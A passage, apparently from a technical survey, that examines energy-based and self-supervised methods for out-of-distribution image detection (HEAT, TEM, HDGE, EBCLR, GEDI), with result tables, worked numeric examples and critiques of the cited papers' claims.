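Lafon and colleagues also trained an energy model from scratch on the features. On CIFAR-10, it matched the Gaussian mixture's mean AUROC of 93.3. On CIFAR-100, it reached 79.5, compared with 81.3 for the mixture and 82.1 for the corrected mixture. It was slightly better than the mixture on near OOD but much worse on Textures (84.5 compared with 92.4). When trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data, it lost 12 points, while the mixture lost 0.3. An energy model is therefore most useful here for fine adjustments near the data, and a simple formula such as the Gaussian mixture is safer elsewhere.

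The features probably explain most of the improvement over energy models trained on pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution set, the energy model trained from scratch scored 89.4, compared with 67 for JEM's density. But the Gaussian mixture scored 89.0 on the same features, and the classifier's confidence alone scored 87.9.

A better fit to the features does not always improve detection either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture to ResNet-50 features, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse. One possible reason is that an accurate covariance gives heavy weight to directions in which the training features barely vary. If the standard deviation in such a direction is 0.1, a shift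 of 0.5 adds 25 to the squared distance, compared with 0.25 under the identity matrix. If that direction does not help distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the larger value is mostly noise.

In the same paper, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten points on average, but the researchers needed out-of-distribution images to find those directions. Directions chosen for one test set made detection worse on others.

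### HEAT against other detectors

Lafon and colleagues compared HEAT with other detectors that use the same trained classifier. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. DICE computes the logits from only the most important weights. The values are again mean FPR95 and AUROC, and ImageNet has its own four test sets.

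| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's energy | 32.6 / 91.8 | 74.3 / 79.0 | 57.7 / 87.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 33.0 / 93.7 | 69.2 / 81.4 | 55.0 / 84.7 |
| Gaussian mixture | 35.1 / 93.3 | 66.2 / 81.3 | 49.7 / 88.0 |
| ViM | 28.8 / 93.4 | 68.8 / 82.0 | 48.4 / 89.6 |
| DICE | 32.8 / 91.3 | 75.2 / 77.6 | 35.9 / 90.9 |
| HEAT | 23.5 / 94.8 | 63.9 / 83.0 | 34.4 / 92.6 |

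HEAT has the best average on all three training sets, beating the best alternative by 1.0 to 1.7 points of AUROC, and adds only about 4% to the classifier's running time. One of the paper's tables lists HEAT's ImageNet AUROC as 92.0, but the four individual results average 92.6.

Nearest neighbours and HEAT both improved with better features. Replacing the ImageNet classifier with one trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of same-class images together, raised the AUROC of nearest neighbours from 84.7 to 90.6 and that of HEAT from 92.6 to 94.6.

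With a vision transformer, HEAT scored only half a point higher than plain Mahalanobis distance (96.5 versus 96.0). HEAT did worse on iNaturalist, where it accepted 6.9% of the unfamiliar images and Mahalanobis distance accepted 2.1%. With such a network, Mahalanobis distance is hard to improve on and much simpler to use.

### A transformer energy model on compressed images

Lee and colleagues' TEM, the large energy model trained on ImageNet, also avoids pixels, using codes from the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The autoencoder compresses each 256-by-256-pixel photograph into 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer than the original. It was trained to reconstruct images rather than classify them, so its codes keep much more visual detail than HEAT's features and do not group images by class.

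Sampling still takes up about 84% of TEM's training computation. Each update runs 40 Langevin steps, mostly starting from codes in a replay buffer of 16,000. The noise is about 600 times weaker than the sampling formula requires for the chosen step size, so the chains are close to plain gradient descent. TEM-XL, the largest version, trained for about six days on four H200 GPUs.

The network outputs energies at three depths, and their sum is the total energy. Training combines contrastive divergence, IGEBM's penalty on large energies, and the sampler loss from Du and colleagues.

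The loss that aligns TEM with DINOv2 supplies information about image content. DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed, processes the same photograph and outputs a feature vector for each patch. TEM learns to make its own features for that patch point in the same direction:

alignment loss = −average over patches of cos(DINOv2 features, TEM features)

where a small extra network first converts TEM's features to the format of DINOv2's. Lee and colleagues apply this loss only to real images, because DINOv2 gives meaningful features only for inputs that resemble photographs. In a smaller version of TEM, it reduced the FID from 42.8 to 19.9. Aligning the negative samples as well gave 36.6.

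TEM has to detect out-of-distribution inputs without a class label. During training, Lee and colleagues replaced the label with an empty one 15% of the time, and they use the energy for this empty label as the detection score. On average, this score detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the prediction errors of DiT and SiT did.

Lee and colleagues argue that the borrowed features cannot explain this lead, because REPA, the method that aligned SiT with DINOv2, did not help SiT. This control does not separate the effect of the energy from that of the borrowed features, because the two scores use the aligned features differently. SiT's score measures how accurately the network predicts each of the 4,096 numbers in a noisy code. That accuracy depends largely on fine detail, so the network could contain excellent information about objects without scoring better. TEM computes its energy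 directly from its internal features, and its first energy output is at about the same depth as the alignment loss, a third of the way through the network. Alignment could therefore greatly improve TEM's score without improving SiT's.

The REPA model had also trained for 4 million steps, and plain SiT for 7 million. Lee and colleagues report no test of TEM without alignment and no results for a nearest-neighbour detector on DINOv2's own features. The latter would show whether the energy improves detection over those features alone.

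### What the features leave out

If a network gives two images the same features, any detector that uses only those features must give them the same score. This includes an energy model fitted to the features, however well it is trained.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

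In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers whose training images all come from one narrow domain, such as medical scans or satellite pictures. If every training image shows colon tissue under a microscope, recognizing that an image is a tissue sample does not help predict the type of tissue. They prove that a representation that keeps only what is needed to predict the labels contains no information about the domain.

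In one experiment, they trained a network on some types of colon tissue and tested it on other types, as well as on chest X-rays, digits, textures and ordinary photographs. The table gives FPR95:

| Detector | Features | New tissue types | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | Tissue classifier | 61.0 | 70.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Tissue classifier | 40.8 | 12.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | Tissue classifier | 40.0 | 13.2 |
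| Nearest neighbours | Unmodified DINOv2 | 67.4 | 0.0 |

The energy score accepted most images from other domains, including 98.5% of the textures. The confidence detector's FPR95 was 38.2% on MNIST digits. The abstract gives 53% for MNIST, but that is the detector's average over all eight outside datasets.

The theorem explains only part of this failure. Mahalanobis distance, computed on the same network's features, detected far more of the same images, so the features retained more information about the domain than the logits did. *CORE* points out that logits reflect only the part of the feature vector that the classifier uses to choose a class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that poor detection does not prove the information is missing.

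A detector using DINOv2's features rejected essentially every image from another domain but accepted two thirds of the images of new tissue types, more than any detector in the table based on the tissue classifier's own features. Yang and colleagues therefore first use nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features to remove images from other domains, then check the rest with a detector on the classifier's features. For colon tissue, this combination accepted 41.5% of the images of new tissue types and 0.2% of those from other domains. It worked less well on a collection of rock photographs, where unusual training images, such as a marble countertop, raised the first threshold so much that 52.5% of the images from other domains passed.

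*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that a self-supervised method can't detect new classes if the features it learns are independent of the ones that determine the labels. This failure can go unnoticed on common benchmarks, because their unfamiliar images often differ from the training data in many ways besides their class.

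## Contrastive learning combined with an energy model

HEAT fits its energy to features that a classifier has already learned. A contrastive loss can train the features and an energy together, because it scores how well two images match. Liu and Abbeel (2020), in *Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Training via Contrastive Learning*, used this idea to build a classifier called HDGE. When trained on CIFAR-10 and using energy to distinguish CIFAR-100 images as out-of-distribution, HDGE reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.67 for JEM. But HDGE never samples from its own model during training, and a classifier also trained to predict image rotations did about as well.

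### The contrastive loss as an energy

Take a batch of three images, a frog, a toad and a truck, and make two altered views of each. The network turns every view into a vector of length 1. For the first view of the frog, InfoNCE compares the second views of all three images. It divides each cosine similarity by a temperature, here 0.5, and applies a softmax:

| Candidate | Similarity | Divided by 0.5 | Exponential | Probability |
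|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.61 |
| Toad | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.27 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.12 |

The loss is −log 0.61, or 0.50.

If we define the energy of a pair as the negative of its similarity divided by the temperature, the softmax is an energy-based model of the second view given the first. Its partition function is the sum over the three candidates, 9.99. For a joint distribution of both views, the partition function would be a sum over every possible pair of images.

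InfoNCE depends only on the conditional distribution, so, like a classifier's loss, it doesn't determine the sum of the exponentials. Suppose another view has similarities of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 to the three candidates. The probabilities are again 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12, but the exponentials now add up to 4.49. The energy of a single view is minus the logarithm of its sum, which is −2.30 for the first view and −1.50 for the second. The loss is the same for both, even though the second view is further from everything in the batch, which may mean that it is unusual.

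### Replacing the partition function with other images

HDGE applies the contrast to class logits instead of pairs of views. Its objective is

α log p(y|x) + (1 − α) log p(x|y)

where the first part is the usual classification term and p(x|y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z(y). JEM adds log p(x) instead. Z(y) covers all possible images, and HDGE replaces it with a sum over K training examples:

log p(x|y) ≈ log [ exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x_i)[y]) ]

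A table of logits for three photographs shows how the two terms differ:

| Photograph | Frog logit | Cat logit | Truck logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Truck | 1 | 0 | 7 |

For the frog photograph, the classification term compares the logits in the first row and gives "frog" a probability of 0.94. The contrastive term compares the logits in the first column and gives the frog photograph a probability of 0.87 among the three. ST-JEM later used the same ratio, with and without generated images among the negatives.

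Liu and Abbeel used K = 65,536, more than the number of images in CIFAR-10. They stored the outputs for earlier training examples in a queue so the network didn't have to process them again. They call the approximation "crude, yet experimentally effective" and know of no formal guarantee for it. Their main argument for it is that training examples have low energy and should therefore contribute a lot to Z(y).

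But the sum leaves out other images that may also have low energy. If the network assigns low energy to images of house numbers, no negative sample corrects it.

Using real images as negatives also prevents the contrastive term from teaching the model how common an image is. Suppose 90% of the images in every class were taken indoors and 10% outdoors, and the two kinds occupy equal volumes of image space. The correct density is nine times higher for indoor images, so their logits should be log 9 = 2.2 higher. But 90% of the negatives are indoor images too, and with many negatives, the contrastive term is on average 0.13 worse with the correct gap than with no gap. An image's frequency cancels out, and the term's best solution describes how strongly the image indicates its label, which the classification term already trains the model to learn. With equally common classes, both terms can reach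 their optimum while every training image has the same energy. HDGE's energy is therefore not an estimate of −log p(x), however large K is.

The published pseudocode is even further from a density model. It normalizes each image's logits, either with a softmax or by dividing them by their vector length, and blocks gradients through the queue. An update can therefore only raise the normalized logit of the correct class on the current image. If the experiments used this code, the term meant to be generative works much like a second classification loss.

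A trained HDGE model can generate images with Langevin sampling, but Liu and Abbeel got better images when they also trained it with JEM's log p(x) term and sampler. They suggest that the contrastive approximation trains the model more to tell categories apart than to estimate density. On CIFAR-10, the combined model had an FID of 37.6 and 94.4% accuracy, compared with 38.4 and 92.9% for JEM.

### HDGE's accuracy and detection

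Without batch normalization, as in JEM, HDGE reached 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one point above the plain network. In a separate comparison, it reached 96.7% on CIFAR-10 and 80.9% on CIFAR-100, against 95.8% and 79.9% for ordinary training. The contrastive term alone gave 96.4% and 80.6%. Training on p(x|y) alone with Langevin sampling had given only 30.1% on CIFAR-10. The normalization in the pseudocode may explain part of the difference, since it limits how far the logits of one class can drift from the others. Liu and Abbeel also report that HDGE is better calibrated than a plain classifier on CIFAR-100, without JEM's loss of accuracy.

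The next table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. It includes two results for the energy of a plain classifier, one from Liu and Abbeel and one from Liu, Owens and colleagues, who introduced the energy score.

| Score | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Energy | HDGE | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Energy | Plain classifier (Liu and Abbeel) | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
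| Energy | Plain classifier (Liu, Owens and colleagues) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Confidence | Plain classifier | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Confidence | HDGE | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Cui and Han list the same three figures for HDGE's energy. The size of HDGE's improvement depends on which plain classifier it is compared with. Liu and Abbeel's does no better than guessing when it ranks images by energy, so HDGE appears to double its performance. Compared with the other plain classifier, the gains are only 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. The two classifiers use different networks, and Liu and Abbeel's has no batch normalization, but it is unclear whether this could cause such a large gap between them. Liu and Abbeel's paper credits its baseline results to Grathwohl and colleagues, whose table has no row for a plain classifier ranking images by energy.

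Ranking images by HDGE's confidence works much better than ranking them by the plain classifier's confidence on CelebA, slightly better on SVHN and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, then, HDGE improves on the classifier only when it ranks images by energy.

Changing K tests whether a better approximation of the partition function improves detection. With K = 64, HDGE's energy scores 0.89 on SVHN, 0.84 on CIFAR-100 and 0.62 on CelebA. With K = 256, the scores are 0.93, 0.90 and 0.76, and raising K to 65,536 adds no more than 0.04. Sixty-four photographs are far too few to represent all possible images, but HDGE with K = 64 still beats JEM on SVHN and CIFAR-100, so most of its advantage on those two sets must come from something other than an accurate estimate of the partition function. More varied negatives seem to help with the faces in CelebA.

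### EBCLR: an energy over two views

Kim and Ye (2022), in *Energy-Based Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, kept the Langevin sampler and dropped the labels. Their method, EBCLR, defines a density over two views of an image:

p(v, v′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / τ) / Z

where z and z′ are the network's vectors for the two views, scaled to length 1, and τ is a temperature. For such vectors, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. With τ = 1, the three candidates for the frog have energies of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, and their probabilities are the same as before.

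As in JEM, the log-likelihood splits into two parts:

log p(v, v′) = log p(v′|v) + log p(v)

Estimated from a batch, the first part is a form of InfoNCE. The second is an energy-based model of single views, with

E(v) = −log Σ exp(−‖z − z′‖² / τ)

In theory the sum runs over every possible partner, but Kim and Ye sum over only the second views in the batch. The two views that had equal losses in the earlier example have energies of −0.30 and 0.50, and this part of the objective trains that difference.

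Training the log p(v) term in EBCLR's objective requires negative samples from the model. Kim and Ye show that if real images replace the model's distribution in this term, log p(v) no longer depends on the network's weights and only InfoNCE remains. The same cancellation occurs in HDGE. EBCLR's objective therefore differs from ordinary contrastive learning only because it uses generated samples.

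For CIFAR-10, the sampler works as follows:

1. Take starting images from a buffer of 50,000 earlier samples, and replace 20% of them with real views from the training data.
2. Move each image ten steps down E(v) with a step size of 0.05, limiting the gradient for each pixel to between −1 and 1.
3. At every step, add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 if the chain is new, 0.037 if it has run once before, 0.023 if twice, and 0.01 after that.
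4. Use the results as negatives and return them to the buffer.

JEM++ introduced the limit on gradients because samples with extreme pixel values made training diverge. The decreasing noise lets a new chain explore first and then settle at a low energy. With constant noise of 0.01, learning was fast at first but levelled off because the samples lacked variety. With 0.05, it started slowly but eventually did better.

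Restarting chains from real views instead of random noise made early training much faster. It could also weaken detection, because such chains may miss low-energy regions far from the data. Kim and Ye did not test whether EBCLR's energy can be used to detect unfamiliar images.

### Small batches and few epochs

Kim and Ye instead measured the quality of the features, by freezing the network and training a linear classifier on them. The table gives its accuracy in per cent after 100 epochs:

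| Batch size | Negative pairs per matching pair | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | CIFAR-10, EBCLR | CIFAR-100, SimCLR | CIFAR-100, EBCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 65.2 | 77.6 | 36.9 | 48.8 |
| 64 | 126 | 67.6 | 78.2 | 39.1 | 49.8 |
| 128 | 254 | 69.0 | 77.3 | 43.0 | 49.1 |

SimCLR loses accuracy as the batch shrinks, while EBCLR barely changes, plausibly because the Langevin samples supply a learning signal that does not depend on finding difficult negatives in the batch. EBCLR also beat three other self-supervised methods. The best of them on CIFAR-10 was BYOL, which uses no negatives and reached 70.9%. After 200 epochs, EBCLR's lead was smaller, at 80.0% to 75.3%.

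Kim and Ye also emphasize speed. On CIFAR-10, EBCLR needed only 15 epochs to match what SimCLR reached in 100. But if each Langevin step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, an EBCLR epoch takes roughly 11 times as much as an ordinary epoch. Its 15 epochs are then equivalent to 165 ordinary ones, so EBCLR probably doesn't save computation. In the main comparison, EBCLR also used a different optimizer and batches half the size of the other methods' batches, which gave it twice as many updates per epoch. Kim and Ye found EBCLR difficult to apply to ImageNet because of the sampling steps and the buffer.

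The ablation of the generative term is more informative, because it changes only the weight on log p(v). On CIFAR-10, a weight of 1, which corresponds to the true joint likelihood, gave poor features. Accuracy was highest at a weight of 0.1 and fell below that, so the generative term does improve the features, but only at a small weight.

Image generation works best with the opposite balance. Kim and Ye trained on FashionMNIST with the full generative term and varied the weight of the contrastive term. The FID was 40.8 without the contrastive term and fell to 7.7 with a weight of 0.1, but rose to 17.0 with equal weights and 139.2 with a weight of 10. Each objective therefore helps the other when it has about a tenth of the other's weight. Kim and Ye suspect that a larger network would reduce the conflict between the two objectives.

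Using E(v) to detect unfamiliar images would require choosing a set of reference views to sum over. With Kim and Ye's temperature of 0.1, the nearest reference view contributes almost all of the sum. For example, squared distances of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 give an energy of 2.0, almost exactly the smallest squared distance divided by 0.1. The score would therefore resemble those of nearest-neighbour detectors, which work on features from any network.

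### Self-supervised training without a generative term

Self-supervision can improve out-of-distribution detection even when the training does not model the density of the inputs. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) rotated CIFAR-10 images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a classifier with a second output that predicted the rotation. They argue that this forces the network to learn about shape, since texture alone does not reveal whether a zebra is upside down.

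The table compares this network with an ordinary classifier that ranks images by confidence. The figures are AUROC in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Test set | Plain classifier | With rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 90.9 |
| SVHN | 91.9 | 98.9 |
| Textures | 87.9 | 97.4 |
| Places365 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| LSUN | 88.5 | 93.2 |
| Mean of all eight sets | 91.4 | 96.2 |

HDGE's energy scored 91 on CIFAR-100 and 96 on SVHN, so predicting rotations works as well on CIFAR-100 and better on SVHN. The networks differ, so the comparison is imprecise, but the equal performance on CIFAR-100 makes it hard to attribute HDGE's result to generative learning. Near-OOD detection still needs much improvement, since FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell only from 45.9 to 44.9.

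Some of the gain comes from the score. Besides the class probabilities, it uses how well the network predicts the rotation of four rotated copies of the test image. (The printed formula adds the two parts, although a high value of the first indicates a familiar image and a high value of the second an unfamiliar one, so one of them needs a minus sign.)

Self-supervised detection does not require class labels. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks on a single CIFAR-10 class and treated the other nine as unfamiliar. Networks trained to predict rotations and small shifts reached a mean AUROC of 90.1, compared with 87.3 for a detector trained on auxiliary outliers. Adding those outliers to the self-supervised method raised the mean to 95.6.

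*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) used contrastive learning to raise the result without outliers to 94.3. Like SimCLR, CSI treats crops and recoloured copies of an image as matches, but it treats rotated copies as negatives, so the network learns to tell them apart from the original. It also learns to predict the rotation. Rotated copies serve part of the same purpose as Langevin samples in an energy-based model, because they are artificial outliers close to the data, and they take almost no computation to produce. Tack and colleagues report that treating them as negatives improves detection significantly but does not improve the features for ordinary classification. A method's classification accuracy, such as EBCLR's, is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect unfamiliar images.

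CSI's basic score is the cosine similarity between an image and its nearest training image, multiplied by the length of the image's feature vector before scaling. The full method averages this score over rotations and adds the output of the rotation classifier. Tack and colleagues found that even plain SimCLR detects unfamiliar images reasonably well with a suitable score. In Liu and Abbeel's comparison, however, a contrastively pre-trained network with a linear classifier did worse than a plain classifier when it ranked images by confidence, scoring only 0.80 on CIFAR-100 and 0.58 on CelebA. The confidence score doesn't include similarity to the training images or feature length, which may be why the same kind of pre-training looks so much weaker there.

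*Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) reports that contrastive training also helps classifiers with several classes. The reported gains on common benchmarks are significant, especially for near OOD, and the method uses no examples labelled as out-of-distribution. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists the method at 92.9 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, slightly above HDGE.

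On that pair of datasets, no detection gain remains that only a generative term could explain. The evidence on CelebA faces is less clear. Detection by confidence improved from 0.62 with the plain classifier to 0.81 with HDGE, and almost as much with JEM, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not test on CelebA. EBCLR gives better evidence that sampling from the model is useful, but only for features and generated images. A direct test for detection would train EBCLR with weights of 0.1 and zero on log p(v), then rank the same images by E(v) under both networks.

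## Self-supervised clustering combined with an energy model (GEDI)

EBCLR builds its energy from the similarity between two views of an image. GEDI, short for "generative and discriminative", instead uses the scores a self-supervised network produces when it sorts unlabelled images into clusters, just as JEM uses class logits (Sansone and Manhaeve, 2024, *Unifying Self-Supervised Clustering and Energy-Based Models*). Trained on SVHN, GEDI reached an AUROC of 0.80 with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set, compared with 0.10 for the same network without the generative term. Trained on CIFAR-10, it reached only 0.57 on SVHN. The generative term did not improve the clusters on any of the three image datasets.

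### A likelihood bound in three steps

Self-supervised losses do not look like likelihoods. Sansone and Manhaeve's first step is to write three families of them (contrastive, negative-free and cluster-based) in a common form, as part of a lower bound:

average log p(x) ≥ −H + D

H is the entropy of the data, and D is the discriminative term, which depends on the method. For InfoNCE, D is the log-probability that the network picks out each image from the others. For CorInfoMax, a negative-free method, D is higher when features are uncorrelated with each other and similar across two views of an image. For SwAV, a cluster-based method, D is higher when the network assigns an image and its altered copy to the same cluster. H depends only on the data, so training can change only D, and ordinary self-supervised learning ignores H.

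The average of the true log p(x) is exactly −H, so the inequality only requires that D is never positive, apart from constants that training cannot change. Any penalty on the network would satisfy it. The bound gives the three families a common notation, but it does not imply that a network with a better D has learned more about the density of its inputs.

The second step replaces −H with something a network can learn:

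−H ≥ average log p_model(x)

The gap between the two sides is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from the true distribution. Suppose the data consist of two equally common images, so −H is −0.69. A model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to each of them, and 0.2 to a third image that never occurs, has an average log-likelihood of −0.92. Training the model to close this gap of 0.22 is ordinary maximum likelihood. The model could be a variational autoencoder, a normalizing flow or a diffusion model. Combining an energy-based model with a contrastive D gives EBCLR.

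In the third step, GEDI computes an energy from the clustering network's own logits, using JEM's formula with y as one of c clusters instead of a labelled class. The logit f(x)[y] is the dot product of the image's feature vector and the centre of cluster y, divided by a temperature. The generative term again trains the overall level of the logits.

### What shared weights change

The first two steps allow the two parts to be combined but do not make them interact. If the energy model had its own weights, maximizing the sum would train two networks independently.

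Sansone and Manhaeve had already tested the effect of sharing weights in an earlier, two-stage version of the method, described in *GEDI* (2022). In that version, the energy is a separate output of the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features. The first stage trains only the energy model. The second continues that training and adds clustering and a negative-free loss.

The energy model also creates extra training images for the clustering. The procedure moves an image in ten small random steps, removing from each step the part that points up or down the density. For example, if the density rises in the direction (1, 0) and the random step is (0.02, 0.01), only (0, 0.01) remains. The density therefore stays roughly constant as the image changes, and the network learns to put the result in the same cluster as the original.

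Sansone and Manhaeve trained a variant with separate encoders for the energy and the clusters to test whether sharing an encoder matters. The table gives AUROC for the gradient-norm score, under which an image counts as typical if log p(x) is nearly flat around it. The full version adds the negative-free loss to the shared encoder.

| Trained on | Tested on | Energy model alone | Separate encoders | Shared encoder | Full version |
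|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

With separate encoders, the scores are within 0.01 of those of the energy model alone, as expected if clustering cannot change the energy model's weights. Sharing the encoder changes the scores a lot. It raises them by about 0.2 when the model is trained on SVHN, but lowers them by 0.12 or 0.15 when SVHN is the out-of-distribution dataset.

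Sharing an encoder instead of using separate ones also improved the clusters. Sansone and Manhaeve measure these by normalized mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when the clusters are unrelated to the true classes and 1 when they match them perfectly. With two equally common classes, clusters that agree with the classes 90% of the time score only 0.53. Sharing raised NMI from 0.21 to 0.31 on SVHN, but by no more than 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Generated images became worse on all three datasets, with FID on CIFAR-10 rising from 209 to 265. This is the competition between objectives that Sustek and colleagues, and Kim and Ye, also suspected in small networks.

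### Three losses and three failures

The 2024 version of GEDI has one training stage and creates no extra images for clustering. It minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

- The generative loss is the average of −log p(x). As in JEM, its gradient comes from the difference in energy between real images and Langevin samples.
- The invariance loss is −Σ p(y|x′) log p(y|x), where x′ is an altered copy of x. It is low when the network confidently assigns both to the same cluster.
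- The prior loss is −Σ (1/c) log q(y), where q(y) is the average probability of cluster y over all the training images. It is lowest when every cluster receives an equal share.

The bound gives each loss a weight of 1. The experiments on SVHN and CIFAR-10 used weights of 1 for the generative loss, 50 for invariance and 25 for the prior. Because the invariance and prior terms can only lower the bound, larger weights on them keep it valid but make it looser.

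*The Triad of Failure Modes and a Possible Way Out* (Sansone, 2023) defines the three failures that these losses should prevent. In representation collapse, the network gives every image the same feature vector. In cluster collapse, it puts every image in the same cluster with certainty. Label inconsistency means that shuffling the predictions among images, while leaving those for their altered copies in place, does not change the loss. The loss then does not stop the network from putting a frog and a recoloured copy of it in different clusters.

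Suppose there are two clusters, and half the images are frogs and half are trucks. The losses for different outcomes are as follows:

| Outcome | Invariance loss | Prior loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frogs 99% in cluster A, trucks 99% in cluster B | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Every image 99% in cluster A | 0.06 | 2.31 |
| Each image 99% in one cluster, its copy 99% in the other | 4.56 | 0.69 |
| Same features for every image, 50% in each cluster | 0.69 | 0.69 |

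Only the prior loss penalizes the second outcome, cluster collapse, and only the invariance loss penalizes the third, label inconsistency. The generative loss allows cluster collapse because, if one cluster has by far the highest logit for every image, the energy is roughly minus that logit, which can still match any density. It allows label inconsistency because it never compares an image with its copy.

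The generative loss penalizes representation collapse. If all possible images have the same features, they also have the same energy, so the model assigns them equal probability. In the example with two real images and one that never occurs, each would get a probability of 1/3, and the loss would be 1.10, compared with 0.69 for a perfect model.

Sansone's theorem states which failures each loss allows when the network minimizes that loss alone:

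| Loss | Representation collapse | Cluster collapse | Label inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Rules out | Allows | Allows |
| Invariance | Allows | Allows | Rules out |
| Prior | Allows | Rules out | Allows |

Each failure is ruled out by exactly one of the three losses, and Sansone and Manhaeve conclude that minimizing all three guarantees a solution without any of these failures. SwAV instead relies on asymmetries between the two views. It treats the cluster assignment of one view as a fixed target, so no gradient flows through it, and rescales the assignments with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm so that all clusters receive equal shares. GEDI treats both views the same way and needs neither the fixed target nor the rescaling.

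Cluster collapse is a practical problem. In one experiment, Sansone and Manhaeve trained a network on triples of MNIST digits, supervised only by the rule that the third digit is the sum of the other two. A network trained on this rule alone labeled every digit zero, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0, and its accuracy was 10%. Adding GEDI's training, with the arithmetic rule in place of the invariance loss, raised accuracy to 42% with 100 triples and 96% with 1,000. The prior loss is the obvious explanation, because it penalizes a network that labels every digit zero. The experiment did not include a version without the generative loss, so it doesn't show whether that loss also helped.

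### Does preventing collapse require a generative term?

According to the theorem, only the generative loss rules out representation collapse, which suggests that this loss is essential. But Sansone and Manhaeve never observed collapse in the experiments without this loss. They suggest that the dynamics of gradient descent may steer training away from collapse, and Sansone notes that this needs further analysis.

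A simpler explanation is that minimizing the other two losses together already rules out representation collapse. If every image has the same features, every image also has the same cluster probabilities. The invariance loss can then reach its minimum of zero only if those probabilities put everything in one cluster, and the prior loss can reach its minimum only if they are equal across clusters, so the two losses cannot both be at their minimum.

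With two clusters and equal weights, the sum of the two losses for such a network is at least 1.39. Confident, balanced and consistent clusters bring the sum close to 0.69. Other positive weights change these numbers but not the conclusion. The theorem is correct about each loss on its own, but the generative loss is not needed to rule out any of the three failures at the optimum.

Sansone and Manhaeve's check on training supports this reading. They point out that the invariance and prior losses have known minimums, zero and the logarithm of the number of clusters, so anyone can tell from the training curves whether training has failed. On two toy datasets with two clusters, the losses reached about 0 and 0.69. The check does not use the value of the generative loss.

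An argument about the best possible solution does not prove that training will find it. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) analyses a simplified model of training that consists only of feature vectors and labels. This model does not collapse when the data are perfectly classifiable. If a small fraction of the samples cannot be classified consistently, performance improves at first, but a slower process then leads to collapse. Stopping the gradient, as SwAV does, allows solutions that do not collapse. The model is not GEDI and has different losses, but its behaviour suggests that clean toy data and short training runs are weak tests of whether a method avoids collapse.

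The generative term could still prevent subtler failures. Suppose the network maps all frog pictures to one feature vector and all truck pictures to another. The invariance and prior losses are then as low as possible, but every frog picture has the same energy, however unusual it is. The generative loss would penalize this, because some frog pictures are more common than others.

*Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) calls this failure intracluster collapse and describes another in which the features use only some of their available dimensions. It identifies conditions sufficient to avoid both, along with representation and cluster collapse, and enforces them through the loss and the projector, the last part of the network. It reports better clustering and classification than popular self-supervised methods on four image datasets, including ImageNet-100, a 100-class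 subset of ImageNet. If a suitable loss and projector are enough to prevent collapse, a generative term has to be justified by other benefits, such as out-of-distribution detection.

### Clustering with and without the generative term

The two toy datasets contain points in the plane. "Moons" consists of two interlocking half-circles, and "circles" of one ring inside another. An altered copy of a point is the same point with a little noise. Sansone and Manhaeve repeated each experiment five times and report the mean NMI:

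| Method | Moons | Circles |
|---|---|---|
| Generative loss only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| SwAV | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| GEDI without the prior loss | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GEDI without the invariance loss | 0.11 | 0.22 |
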